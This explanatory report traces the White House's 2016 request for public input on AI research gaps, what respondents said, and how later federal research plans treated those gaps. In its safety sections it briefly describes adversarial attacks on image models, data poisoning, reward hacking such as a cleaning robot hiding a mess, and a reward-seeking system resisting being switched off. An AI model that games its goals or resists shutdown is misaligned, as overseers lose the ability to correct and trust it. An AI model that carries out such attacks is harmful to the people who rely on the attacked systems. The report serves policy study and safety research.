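# The AI research gaps the White House asked about in 2016, and what became of them

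## What did the White House ask in 2016, and why?

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the American public eleven questions about artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people normally do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. The sixth was which gaps in AI research most needed filling. Scientists, companies, non-profit groups and private citizens replied, and that October the government issued a national plan for AI research. Later administrations have revised the plan, and the 2016 answers provide a baseline for judging how far research has since filled those gaps.

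Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies coordinate their research, as the council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains.

A request for information (RFI) is a published government notice that invites anyone to comment and commits the government to nothing. Nobody has to reply, and nobody earns anything by replying. In OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) the office warned that the government would pay neither for preparing a response nor for using what was in it. A later notice, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds the legal footing: responses are not offers, so the government cannot turn one into a binding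 contract. Officials still use the instrument. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* holds the replies to one from April and May 2025, on rewriting the research plan. (NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies.)

### The timetable and the eleven topics

On 3 May 2016, OSTP announced four public workshops and a report to follow. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* reprints the announcement, in which OSTP invited "anyone interested" to give input. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, saw the workshops as a sign that AI had become a prominent topic. The first workshop, in Seattle on 24 May, covered law and governance. Washington followed on 7 June with AI for social good, Pittsburgh on 28 June with safety and control, and New York on 7 July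 with social and economic effects. OSTP added a fifth event in Palo Alto on 23 June. The National Science and Technology Council reported that more than 2,000 people came in person and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

The request appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, on 27 June, and people had until 22 July to respond. OSTP took replies by web form, fax or post and would not consider any over 2,000 words. Respondents could skip questions but had to number the ones they answered. OSTP said it wanted a view of AI "across all sectors" so that it could recommend directions for research. It received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, released on 6 September. Both also held posts on the interagency subcommittee that was writing the promised report.

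The first four topics match the four workshops, which covered law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Topics 5 and 6 are about research itself. Topic 7 covers training and universities' trouble keeping their AI teachers, and topic 8 covers ways to encourage research across disciplines. Topic 9 is a request for useful data sets, topic 10 is about the role prizes and similar incentives could play, and topic 11 is open to anything else.

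The web form seems to have had a shorter list. Several respondents in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the file of all the responses, refer to nine topics, with "any additional information" as the ninth. Judging by their numbering, the form left out data sets and prizes. Topic 6 had the same number in both versions, but an answer marked "9" could refer to either of two topics.

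### Topic 6 and its neighbours

In topic 6, OSTP asked for "the most important research gaps in AI" that had to be filled to advance the field and benefit the public. In topic 5, it asked for "the most pressing, fundamental questions in AI research" that were common to most or all scientific fields. Topic 3 was "the safety and control issues for AI".

These requests overlap, so one answer can fit several of them. If nobody has a method for proving that a self-driving car will always brake for a pedestrian, that is a research gap, and closing it would clearly benefit the public. It is also a safety problem, because the car might fail to brake. The underlying difficulty, reasoning about software that learns its behaviour from data, is as fundamental as any in the subject.

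Respondents' answers to topics 3, 5 and 6 overlapped. Tuna Oezer of the company System AI raised the lack of formal ways to check AI software under topics 3 and 5, and wrote under topic 6 that progress on it might matter most where such software can do damage. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Vanderbilt University gave one answer for all three topics, about attackers who fool or corrupt learning systems. Stefano Albrecht of the University of Texas at Austin read the rider in topic 5 as "common to most or all AI research", which is a different question from the one in the notice. The research gaps that respondents identified are therefore spread across all three sets of answers in OSTP's file, and the answers to topic 6 alone leave out a good part of them.

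Topics 3 and 6 also overlapped for a substantive reason. Bur, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, quoted the Pittsburgh workshop's website, where the organisers wrote that many technical leaders traced the main limits on using AI to doubts about its safety. If those leaders were right, work on safety would also advance the field, and there would be little distinction between the two topics.

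### What "research gap" can mean

The word "gap" is harder to interpret than the numbering. Some respondents used it to mean something nobody knew how to do. Roger Schank of Socratic Arts, for example, wanted computers that understand language, including the goals and allusions behind the words. Money may help close a gap like that, but someone also has to come up with the idea.

Other respondents used "gap" to mean work that researchers could start at once if it were funded. Wilson Engel of West Desert Enterprises answered topic 6 by proposing a new federal agency for advanced AI research and a grant programme for small businesses, but he named no scientific problem. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville described a shortage of safety researchers, though under topic 3. He estimated that about 10,000 scientists worked on making machines more capable and only about 100 on keeping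 them safe, and that safety work received an even smaller share of the funding.

A third group described techniques that already worked but that nobody was using for public purposes. Kim Rees of the design firm Periscopic pointed to a chatbot that contested parking tickets and asked why overworked public defenders had nothing like it. Henry Claypool of the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar case for people with disabilities and chronic illness. The obstacles here are limited budgets, data and attention in public agencies, which a new algorithm would not fix.

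The difference determines what would count as filling the gap. A funding shortage ends when the money arrives, even if the research fails, but a problem can remain unsolved however much is spent on it. A subject can be a gap in more than one sense. Yampolskiy, for example, thought safety was both unsolved and severely underfunded. Terry Bollinger, writing for himself, rejected the premise of topic 6, arguing that making sure the public benefits was "an economic and policy issue, not a technology gap issue". Another respondent in OSTP's file objected that nobody had defined "public good" or said how to measure it. He was hostile to public spending in general, but his objection holds regardless, since topic 6 made public benefit a condition and gave no test for it.

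### Why the government should pay for any of it

The economic case depends on who collects the benefits of research. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million on a better way to test software. The method would save its users $50 million in all, but competitors could copy it freely, so the laboratory would recover only $6 million. The country would gain $40 million overall, but the laboratory would lose $4 million, so it doesn't do the project. A firm has reason to pass over any project that costs more than the firm itself can collect, even when the total benefit to everyone is much greater than the cost.

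The National Science and Technology Council applied this reasoning to basic research, meaning long-term work done only for the sake of knowledge. It cited economists' estimates that actual spending on research and development was a quarter to a half of the best level for growth. Researchers also pointed out that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to mature industrial use, and that enthusiasm for AI had collapsed before, in what the field calls an "AI winter". Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016.

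The estimate of a quarter to a half is for research and development in general, not AI specifically. Some of the testimony also came from interested parties, since the research agencies were the ones who reported that AI researchers could put a significant increase to good use.

The argument also has a limit, because, as the National Science and Technology Council conceded, "the private sector will be the main engine of progress on AI". Where a company can sell the result, it already has a reason to pay for the research, and public money may only replace private money or bid up the salaries of the same few experts. David Colleen, whose company SapientX makes conversational software, warned OSTP that high-paying technology firms were already luring professors away. So the economic case is strong for long-range work and for things no customer will buy, such as a testing method that everyone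 can copy, but weak for products that firms are racing to improve anyway. The council took much the same view and recommended that federal money favour basic and long-term research.

Kenneth Blum of the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines wrote that commercial AI develops behind closed doors, which leaves the public exposed to unintended consequences and without an informed debate. That reason for public funding holds however much companies invest, although Blum was also asking for a large programme in his own centre's field. Vorobeychik doubted that officials should choose topics at all. He advised funding AI research broadly and letting researchers pick the questions, because number theory once seemed far from any use and later became a foundation of cryptography. On that view, any answers to topic 6 would be a poor guide to spending.

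### Five terms

Much of the AI behind these debates relies on machine learning, which is the source of most of the difficulties below. The programmer takes past cases, such as log-in attempts that staff have marked as honest or fraudulent, and a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the model sorts the cases well, so the programmer does not write out the rules for a decision.

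*Explainability* is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a given output. If a bank uses a program to refuse a customer a loan, she will want to know whether her income, debts or postcode decided it. Secrecy is part of the problem, but the National Science and Technology Council pointed out that even engineers who know a trained model's entire procedure with mathematical precision can have too much information to interpret.

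*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on because it is safe, secure, fair and does what it is meant to do. People may rely on a system that does not deserve it. The council's report gives an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to spot false names. The model learns that a unique first name is often invented. This rule works well on average but wrongly flags members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names, even though nobody intended this and the training data described the population correctly.

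People often confuse *verification* and *validation*. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what users need. A hospital lift can match its drawings exactly and still be too short for a bed. Both checks are harder for software that learns, because no specification sets out in advance what a trained model should do in every case.

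*Human-AI collaboration* means people and AI systems sharing a task, including how control passes between them. A familiar example is a car that steers itself on the motorway and returns control to the driver at roadworks. The seconds around that handover are the dangerous part. Sharing a task can also reduce errors. In a study that the National Science and Technology Council cited, an AI system looking for cancer in images of lymph node cells was wrong 7.5 per cent of the time and a pathologist 3.5 per cent. Together they were wrong 0.5 per cent of the time.

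*Evaluation* is measuring what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what effect it has in use. In a driving test, the examiner picks streets the learner has not rehearsed. Developers similarly hold back part of their data from training, called the test set, and score the trained model on it. The score measures how well the model handles cases like those in the test set, and is less informative about anything else. Researchers had already made images that looked like random noise to a person but that image-labelling models confidently labelled as specific objects. A test set also cannot show whether patients do better once a hospital has installed the system.

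### What kind of evidence the responses are

The 161 responses come from people who heard about the request and chose to write, and some heard much later than others. Wright (2016), in *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, told readers of a computing-research blog about the request the day after it was published. One small-scale AI programmer found out on 20 July, two days before the deadline, and wrote to ask for a couple more weeks.

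Institutional respondents were also self-selected. Wright (2016) reported in *The Future of AI* that the Computing Community Consortium, which runs that blog, co-hosted the Washington workshop and then filed its own response. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a formal submission from an advocacy group, is dated the closing day. Some respondents had commercial interests. Colleen, whose company makes conversational AI, urged the government to shift funds towards it.

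The figure of 161 is also not the number of people who responded. Among the first 79 entries in OSTP's file, six come from someone who already had an entry, and two of those six repeat the earlier text word for word. The programmer who asked for more time has two entries because she forgot to give her email address in the first. Another entry asks where to send documents. One respondent welcomes artificial overlords, another suggests putting the questions to the AI, and a third signs himself Master Yoda of the Jedi Order, which suggests that nobody checked names. OSTP printed all these entries in one numbered sequence with essays by university professors, without giving any entry more weight than the others.

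The responses were not a representative sample, so a percentage calculated from them would not show what AI researchers believed in 2016, still less what Americans believed. They do show that particular people, many of them well informed, saw particular gaps that summer and gave reasons that a reader can judge. The National Science and Technology Council was suitably careful when it cited the responses on the lack of diversity among AI workers. It wrote that "many" of them discussed the problem and did not give a figure.

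## What did respondents say was missing?

Safety drew some of the most detailed answers. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on risks from powerful technologies, told OSTP under topic 6 that 18 subfields needed much more research. They include interpretability (working out what a trained model is doing inside), formal verification (checking a program by mathematical proof) and safe exploration (letting a system try things without doing damage). Their common aim is value alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Under topic 3, Mallah explained that this is difficult because people leave out of a goal whatever they take for granted, so a system can meet the goal as written in a way nobody wanted. He thought that adding one more rule would only push the system towards the next easiest loophole.

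Under topic 8, Mallah asked for at least 5 per cent of AI funding to go to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety, and for that amount to grow as AI funding grew. He did not say how he arrived at 5 per cent. Five per cent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2016 would have been about $60 million. If Yampolskiy was right that safety received less than 1 per cent of the funding, Mallah was asking for more than five times the existing share.

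Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave a shorter list under topic 6, of four problems it called "shovel ready":

- Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when people can check only a little of what it does.
- Interruptibility concerns the off switch. A system that earns reward for finishing a task has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, because it earns nothing once it is off.
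- Reward hacking is the loophole problem again. Alex Kozak of X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it.
- Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do, even though people often act against their own interests.

Kozak gave no topic number, but he called several of the same problems the right ones for companies to keep in mind when building products. So at least one large developer saw practical use in this research, regardless of how more advanced AI turned out.

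Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answering topics 3 and 5, was more concerned with problems that would not show up in products in time. He wrote that two advanced systems could cooperate with or threaten each other without exchanging messages if each could simulate the other. Standard game theory does not cover such agents. Surveys of experts gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for machines that outperform people in all areas, and Critch argued that work had to start at once because a new field takes so long to build. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* later called the outcome "very promising", because OSTP's report that autumn recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

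Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, replied that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of "superintelligent AI". He blamed the idea partly on AI victories in narrow games, which had led people to credit machines with general intelligence. But he also called safety research urgent and wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. The two camps agreed on much of the near-term work but disagreed about problems like Critch's.

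Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo went further and thought the fear itself was confused. A robot vacuum cleaner will never climb the wall, they wrote, because neither its program nor its motors allow it, and a learning robot also stays within limits that people set. That is true, but the limits can be very wide. For example, a car's program and motors allow it to drive into a crowd.

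Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at OpenAI described a danger that already existed. Under topic 3, they explained that an attacker can alter a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that no person notices, yet a model reads it as a yield sign. The attacker does not need access to the model, because images that fool one model often fool others. He can train his own model, find images that fool it and use them against the target. The gap existed partly because funders of machine learning tended to call this security research, while security specialists called it machine learning. A funding agency could fix that fairly easily, but someone would still have to invent a defence against the attack.

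### Testing and evaluation

Manuel Beltran, answering topic 6 for Boeing, wanted protocols for testing that an AI system does no harm. He told OSTP that learning systems were "effectively untestable" in the sense that testers can find out much of what such a system does but can never prove that it will not do something wrong. He proposed running the system through random situations and collecting statistics.

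For example, suppose a driving system completes 3,000 random scenarios without an error. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would do this only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. It may still not be zero, and the estimate applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Beltran therefore suggested licensing AI systems, as states license drivers, instead of certifying them as safe. He also wanted each system to have a small fixed core that nothing could override, simple enough to test thoroughly.

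Under topic 3, Beltran recalled a military drone that went out of control over Washington in 2010, and argued that a separate device to monitor the flight controls would have limited the danger. Boeing had a commercial interest in this idea because it was looking into making such a device.

Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis listed safety and trust under topic 6. Under topic 3 he wondered whether developers could show for themselves that a system was safe enough, or whether AI would need clinical trials, as medicines do. Robert Zhang of CloudMinds, whose robots depend on AI in remote data centres, worried about the network connection between the robots and the data centres. If a care robot loses that connection while lifting a patient, the patient is in danger. Under topic 6 he proposed that engineers deliberately put faults into the software to see whether the robot fails safely.

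All of this testing happens before or around release. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 35,000 radiologists and other specialists, wanted to know what happens once a hospital uses the system. Under topic 6, it called for research on how AI tools affect image reading, diagnostic accuracy and the speed of work. Under topic 5, it added that the tools could affect doctors' decisions for better or worse. A program can find tumours very well in a test and still do harm if doctors stop looking for anything it has not marked. The College also wanted standards for structuring images and data, without which researchers at different hospitals would struggle to compare results.

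### People and machines on the same task

Besides verification, Tuna Oezer of System AI named only one gap under topic 6, the interaction between people and machines. Misunderstandings there can cause accidents, and operators can misread results. He told OSTP that AI would keep improving in other respects, but that the lack of those improvements was not what held back its use.

Smith's answer for AAAI was similar. He expected most of the benefit in the short and medium term to come from systems that support human decision-makers, and he wrote under topic 6 that very few systems could explain their reasoning. Explanations would help people work with a system and judge how far to trust it, and would help investigators after a failure and developers looking for errors.

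Candace Sidner of Worcester Polytechnic Institute said that a robot, to be a good partner, would have to hold a conversation with the right gestures, follow social norms, respond to emotion, and learn a new task from a few instructions, without large amounts of data. She cited experiments in which people worked faster or made fewer mistakes with robots that had some of these abilities. But researchers had hardly studied what happens when people and robots work together repeatedly over weeks or months. Longer studies matter because a one-hour experiment would show little of the effects that concerned Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University. She warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine that seems intelligent, and asked what automation does to people's own skills.

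### Data and tools

Smith's third concern under topic 6, besides explanation and the difficulty of building ethical principles into machines, was bias. He distinguished bias in the data from bias in the learning algorithm's assumptions. A bank's loan records are a simple example of biased data, because they show whether borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Smith told OSTP that researchers still had to work out how to define, detect and control bias.

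Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that discriminatory results come from biased information that people have fed to the machine, and he asked the government to release better data. Better data would often help, but it isn't enough on its own, since the model in Hardt's false-name example was unfair to a minority even with accurate data.

Several respondents asked more for resources, such as data and software, than for new discoveries, and money can fill gaps of that kind fairly predictably. Daniel Bryant, a software engineer who called his answer only "tangentially" relevant to topic 6, complained that AI programs often cannot read PDF files properly, and asked for a replacement format designed for machines. Ned Finkle of the chip maker NVIDIA asked under topic 6 for large data sets on car safety, medical diagnosis and video surveillance. He also wanted learning methods that do not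 need labelled examples, which would reduce the need for some of those data sets. Michael Covington, retired from the University of Georgia, wanted free AI software whose parts work together, with no limits on commercial use.

Amir Banifatemi of the XPRIZE Foundation wrote under topic 6 that social programmes were not taking enough advantage of existing advances in vision, speech and language, and that public agencies and charities might not even know what was possible. He wanted guidance for them, and government help in combining industry's separate tools. His foundation, which runs prize competitions, had just launched one for AI, so he had a stake in the subject. His point holds regardless, because improving the technology does not help agencies that don't know it exists.

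### Understanding intelligence first

Monica Lopez-Gonzalez of La Petite Noiseuse Productions thought the largest gap was in knowledge of the human mind, and her answer to topic 6 named perception, consciousness and creativity. Under topic 5, she told OSTP that a program could produce pictures endlessly, but that it would be hard to teach it which ones were moving and which were meaningless. She argued that a machine working through millions of combinations would only arrive at patterns that already existed, so scientists had to understand human creativity before anyone could build a creative machine. She wanted funding for research that joined the sciences and the arts, including research by private companies like hers.

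The weak point in this argument is that engineers can sometimes match a human ability before anyone can explain it. Sean Legassick of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier that year. AlphaGo had learned by imitating expert players and then playing against itself. Kenneth Blum, who also wanted a science of intelligence, admitted that there was much to learn about how people play Go, but DeepMind had evidently not needed that knowledge. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike art, so AlphaGo's win does not refute Lopez-Gonzalez on creativity.

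Under topic 5, Covington wrote, "Discoveries can't be made to order; only implementations can." He feared that a short list of pressing questions would steer researchers towards gadgets.

### Should the law require explanations?

Respondents who wanted more research on explanation disagreed about whether the law should require it. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the strictest demand in their reply to OSTP. They argued that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that can affect someone's welfare unless it can give a coherent story about its reasons. Opponents must be able to challenge that story, as in court, and engineers must be able to change the system if the story does not justify the decision, so that it does not act for the same reason again. Winston and Sussman admitted that deep learning, the method behind most recent successes,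 produced only numbers, not a story. But people cannot explain how they recognise the smell of gas either, though they can still explain why they then woke the neighbours.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted disclosure for a different reason. He expected companies to run conversational systems that learn to influence hundreds of millions of people too subtly for any of them to notice, so he wanted the law to require openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. Under topic 6, he said this would need research on how to detect powerful systems that their owners kept hidden. One way would be to look at the systems' use of electricity and computer chips.

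Day argued against such rules, saying that existing law already covered privacy, safety and ethics and that additional burdens would hold the technology back. Kozak warned that early rules could determine in advance which techniques engineers were allowed to use. Daniel Golden of the medical imaging company Arterys asked who should be liable if an algorithm makes one harmful mistake but improves patients' health on average. He did not want the law to punish developers unreasonably for rare errors if they had made an honest effort and warned users.

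Golden's question shows a drawback of the strict rule, which in 2016 would have kept deep learning out of many hospitals, even where it made fewer mistakes than the alternatives. But a low average error rate is little comfort to a patient who wants to know why the program got her case wrong, and without a reason she can hardly contest the decision. Day himself supported public research into safety and bias, so both sides had reason to fund work on explanation, but they disagreed about what to do until that work succeeded.

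Part of an explanation is possible without a story, and without publishing the model. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method in 2016 that they called quantitative input influence. An investigator replaces one input with a value drawn at random from the population, leaves the others alone, and sees how much the result changes:

*influence of an input = chance of approval with the real value − chance of approval with a random value*

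An imaginary bank uses a model that gives up to 4 points for income, up to 3 for low debt, and either 0 or 2 for postcode. The bank approves anyone with 6 points or more. One applicant gets 3 for income, 2 for debt and 0 for postcode, a total of 5, so the bank refuses her. Her chance of approval with her real values is 0.

| Input replaced | Points she would need | Share of applicants with those points | Influence |
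|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 10% | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Debt | 3 | 30% | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Postcode | 2 | 50% | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

Her postcode counted against her most. The investigator only had to run the model, without reading its code, so a regulator could do this while the bank kept the model secret.

Another applicant has 3 points in total: 2 for income, 1 for debt and 0 for postcode. Replacing any single input can't bring her to 6, so the calculation gives every input zero influence, even though the bank refused her. Datta and his colleagues dealt with this by replacing inputs in groups and averaging each input's contribution.

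Measuring the influence of each input can also miss unfairness. Suppose the applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, and 80 per cent of one group but 20 per cent of the other live in the favoured postcodes. Among people with the first applicant's income and debt, the bank approves 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Yet ethnicity has zero influence, because the model never uses it, so an investigator who tested only for ethnicity would clear the bank. Even the correct finding, that postcode decided the case, does not settle whether postcode is a good reason to refuse a loan, which is what Winston and Sussman wanted people to be able to contest.

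### Replacing workers or assisting them

Respondents also disagreed about what kind of system researchers should build. JoEllen Lukavec Koester of GoodAI, a company in Prague, told OSTP under topic 4 that it wanted AI to work "so that humans don't have to", with a basic income for everyone if necessary. Chris Niccolls, a blogger, argued for self-driving vehicles because he believed they would end road deaths, which numbered 32,719 among Americans in 2013. He offered no evidence for a fall to zero, but even halving the number would save about 16,000 lives a year. He accepted that half or more of 5 million driving jobs could disappear within five to ten years, but thought the lives saved were worth the lost jobs.

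Legassick wanted AI to support human judgement because he expected machines to need several decades to begin to understand social and cultural context. Golden proposed that medical AI should start with tedious tasks, with a clinician approving every decision. Mark Finlayson of Florida International University was more worried about who would own the machines. If a fleet of driverless cars replaces an industry's workers, he wrote, the income once spread among them goes to one company. He asked for social scientists to study how that would affect society, and complained that the people least worried about it expected to benefit.

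Respondents on both sides had interests of their own. GoodAI was building the general-purpose AI it recommended, and the radiologists' College hoped that AI would take over mundane tasks and leave radiologists to interpret images.

Whether AI should assist people or replace them probably depends on the task. When the pathologist and the AI system made fewer errors together than either did alone, keeping the pathologist benefited patients as well as pathologists. In a car, a half-attentive human may make matters worse when taking over control. The choice also affects which research gaps to address first. A system that assists people needs Smith's explanations and Sidner's long studies of people and robots working together, while one that replaces them depends more on Beltran's tests, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

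## How have federal research plans treated these gaps?

On the choice between assisting people and replacing them, the government expected mostly assistance. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), published that October, officials predicted that most AI systems would work with people instead of replacing them. Human-AI collaboration became one of seven strategies for federally funded research:

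1. Long-term research, which might pay off in five years, ten years or later. It includes work on general AI, meaning systems that can handle many kinds of task, and on the theoretical limits of what AI can do.
2. Human-AI collaboration.
3. Ethical, legal and societal implications, including how to turn vague ethical principles into precise designs.
4. Safety and security.
5. Shared datasets and test environments, so that progress would not depend on the few organisations that already owned good data.
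6. Standards and benchmarks for evaluation. A benchmark is a common test on which people can compare systems.
7. The research workforce. The council had no official figures on how many AI experts the country had or needed.

The council said it had not listed the strategies in order of importance. It wrote no rules for AI, left jobs and the economy to other reports, and focused on research that companies were unlikely to pay for. Federal agencies would still choose their own projects.

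### The problems named in 2016

The council called most existing methods for human-AI collaboration "point solutions", each built for one setting, and it wanted methods that would carry over to others. It expected AI systems to play three roles. They could work alongside a person, for example by recalling information. They could step in when someone had too much to deal with, as a ground-proximity warning does for a pilot. Or they could do things people do badly, such as reacting very fast in a nuclear control room. People might trust the system too much or too little in any of these roles.

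The council wanted systems that recognise a user's intentions and emotions, follow social norms and interrupt only when necessary. It also asked for clearer displays, and for speech recognition that can handle noise, strong accents and children's voices. Distance can also make collaboration harder. The council said a message takes 5 to 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover and return, so the rover has to make most decisions itself.

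On safety, the council called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable behaviour "a critical gap". Designers cannot test every situation a system will meet, and a system that keeps learning after release may change. Goals are hard to translate into instructions, and users behave in different ways. The council listed five areas for research:

- *Explainability.* Deep learning gave doctors few reasons they could use to justify a diagnosis. Some older methods do better. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of simple questions, so anyone can follow the path to the answer. But such methods were generally less accurate, and the council wanted systems that could explain their own results.
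- *Trust.* Users should be able to see what a system is doing, have it audited and take back control.
- *Verification and validation.* A system that runs alone for a long time will meet conditions nobody considered. It may need to notice that it is malfunctioning, find the cause and repair itself.
- *Attacks.* An attacker can corrupt the training data, modify the algorithm, or change an object slightly so that the system fails to identify it.
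- *Long-term safety and value alignment.* AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software. The council asked for ways to check that such a system still pursues its designers' goals, to confine it during evaluation, to let it infer what users value, and to give it values that it provably cannot rewrite.

Long-term safety got only one paragraph, which conflicts somewhat with what the council wanted under verification. A system that can repair itself can also change itself, which makes its later behaviour harder to guarantee, but the council did not discuss this.

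The council wanted evaluations to measure explainability, unintended bias, trust and economic impact as well as accuracy. It cited two successes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In 1992 NIST began testing programs that search collections of text, and more than 250 groups had since taken part. It had also tested face recognition since 1993. In both cases the testers could establish the right answer, such as whether two photographs showed the same person. Nobody had an equally clear test of whether an explanation is good, and the council did not propose one.

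The plan closes by recommending that agencies work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out and coordinating the research, perhaps with a new working group on AI. It also recommends that NITRD study how to create and sustain a healthy AI research workforce. The council set no budget or deadline for either.

### Did the public's answers shape the plan?

A government subcommittee commissioned the plan on 15 June 2016, 12 days before OSTP's request for information appeared. It had already asked for clear priorities, a focus on research that industry would not fund, and attention to the supply of researchers, so those features cannot have come from the public's answers. The answers could have informed the choice of strategies, because the task force had almost 12 weeks between the closing date for responses and the date on the plan's cover letter.

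The National Science and Technology Council named the request as one of its sources, along with federal agencies, public meetings, a survey of agencies' spending and published research. It did not explain what it took from each. Several answers do have close counterparts in the plan:

| Answer from the public | Closest passage in the plan |
|---|---|
| Small changes to a stop sign can fool a model (Goodfellow) | Research on small changes that stop a system identifying an object |
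| A separate device should monitor a drone's flight controls (Beltran) | A design in which a separate monitor assesses what the main system does |
| Systems exploit loopholes in their goals (Future of Humanity Institute) | Programmed goals may differ from intended ones |
| Few systems can explain their reasoning (Smith) | Research on systems that explain their own results |
| Public agencies may not know what AI can do for them (Banifatemi) | A possible task force to look for uses of AI across agencies |

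This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because respondents and officials were reading the same research. The council cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper whose running example is a cleaning robot, like the one in Kozak's answer. It also cited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, where Mallah worked, and earlier papers by Yampolskiy. But none of the plan's 113 footnotes refers to an individual answer. The public's answers probably confirmed officials' existing ideas more than they added new ones.

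Other answers have no counterpart in the plan. It omits Critch's problem of advanced systems that cooperate with or threaten each other by simulation, and Hibbard's research on detecting powerful systems that their owners keep hidden. The Future of Humanity Institute wanted work on systems that resist being switched off, but the plan discusses interruptions only when a machine interrupts a person. The plan also omits Sidner's studies of people and robots over weeks or months. Mallah's 5 per cent for safety is missing because the council assigned no shares of funding.

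The plan omitted some topics because the council had ruled out covering regulation and the effects on jobs. Winston and Sussman wanted a ban on systems that cannot explain their decisions, and Finlayson wanted to know who would receive the income of workers replaced by machines. The plan did include the research on explanation that Winston and Sussman's ban would have required.

### The 2019 update

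NITRD invited comments on the plan from 26 September to 26 October 2018. It lists Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the American College of Radiology among the respondents. Lynne Parker, who had co-chaired the 2016 task force, was by then assistant director for AI at OSTP. That December, the government intended the update to include ways of measuring progress, according to the Global Government Forum's *US national AI strategy rethink slated for spring 2019* (2018).

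The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), released in June, updates the 2016 plan. Officials kept the 2016 text with minor edits and put a shaded box of new material at the top of each strategy. They added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government, companies and universities, because many of the nearly 50 responses they received had asked for closer work with the private sector. The update has no section on measuring progress.

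This time there is direct evidence that the council used the comments. It cited the AAAI's response, by Gil (2018) in *AI RFI Responses*, for at least three claims, including that industry was drawing researchers and teachers away from universities. Colleen had made the same complaint in 2016.

Amazon's cloud-computing business objected that the plan set no priorities. The council reported that nobody had called for removing any of the seven strategies, and repeated that the order of the strategies did not indicate importance. That doesn't answer Amazon's objection, since someone can want to keep all seven and still want to know which comes first. An agency with $10 million and two good proposals at $6 million each, one for explaining medical diagnoses and one for faster AI chips, could not use the plan to choose between them because both fit it.

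The council had a reason to avoid a ranking. Agencies have different missions and budgets, and a health agency should not necessarily put the same work first as a defence agency. But without a ranking, how much work a gap receives depends on each agency's priorities, and a subject that is no agency's main mission can easily receive little.

In the new boxes, the National Science and Technology Council said that researchers had learned a great deal about safety since 2016, but that much of it was about new ways for AI to fail. Attackers could make a system do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal private information, and technical solutions "remain elusive". The council now wanted designers to consider safety from the first design through to monitoring in use. It also asked for defences that are mathematically guaranteed to work against a whole class of attackers, a stricter standard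 than stopping attacks that have already been tried.

Evaluation was also uneven, with many tests of accuracy and computing speed but far fewer of trustworthiness. Work on standards had moved faster than work on new benchmarks, which is awkward because a standard that requires a system to be explainable has little effect until someone can measure whether it is.

The government had acted on the 2016 recommendation about coordination. A committee of agency heads now set direction, a subcommittee oversaw the plan, and a working group under NITRD brought together the people who ran research programmes. These changes made it easier for agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work but did not determine which problems to fund.

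### The 2023 update

OSTP asked for comments again in February 2022 and received over 60, most of which mentioned ethical and social questions or safety. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, covering shared problems such as health care and the development of common guidelines and standards. The council also changed the emphasis. Long-term research became "fundamental and responsible" research, equity became an aim of the work on ethics, and the summary opens with the need to manage AI's risks before seizing its opportunities.

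Officials rewrote much more of the text than in 2019. They discussed large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can do many tasks. They also asked for research on the false statements these models make up. Their examples included GPT-4, which OpenAI released about a year after the request for comments, so respondents could not have seen it.

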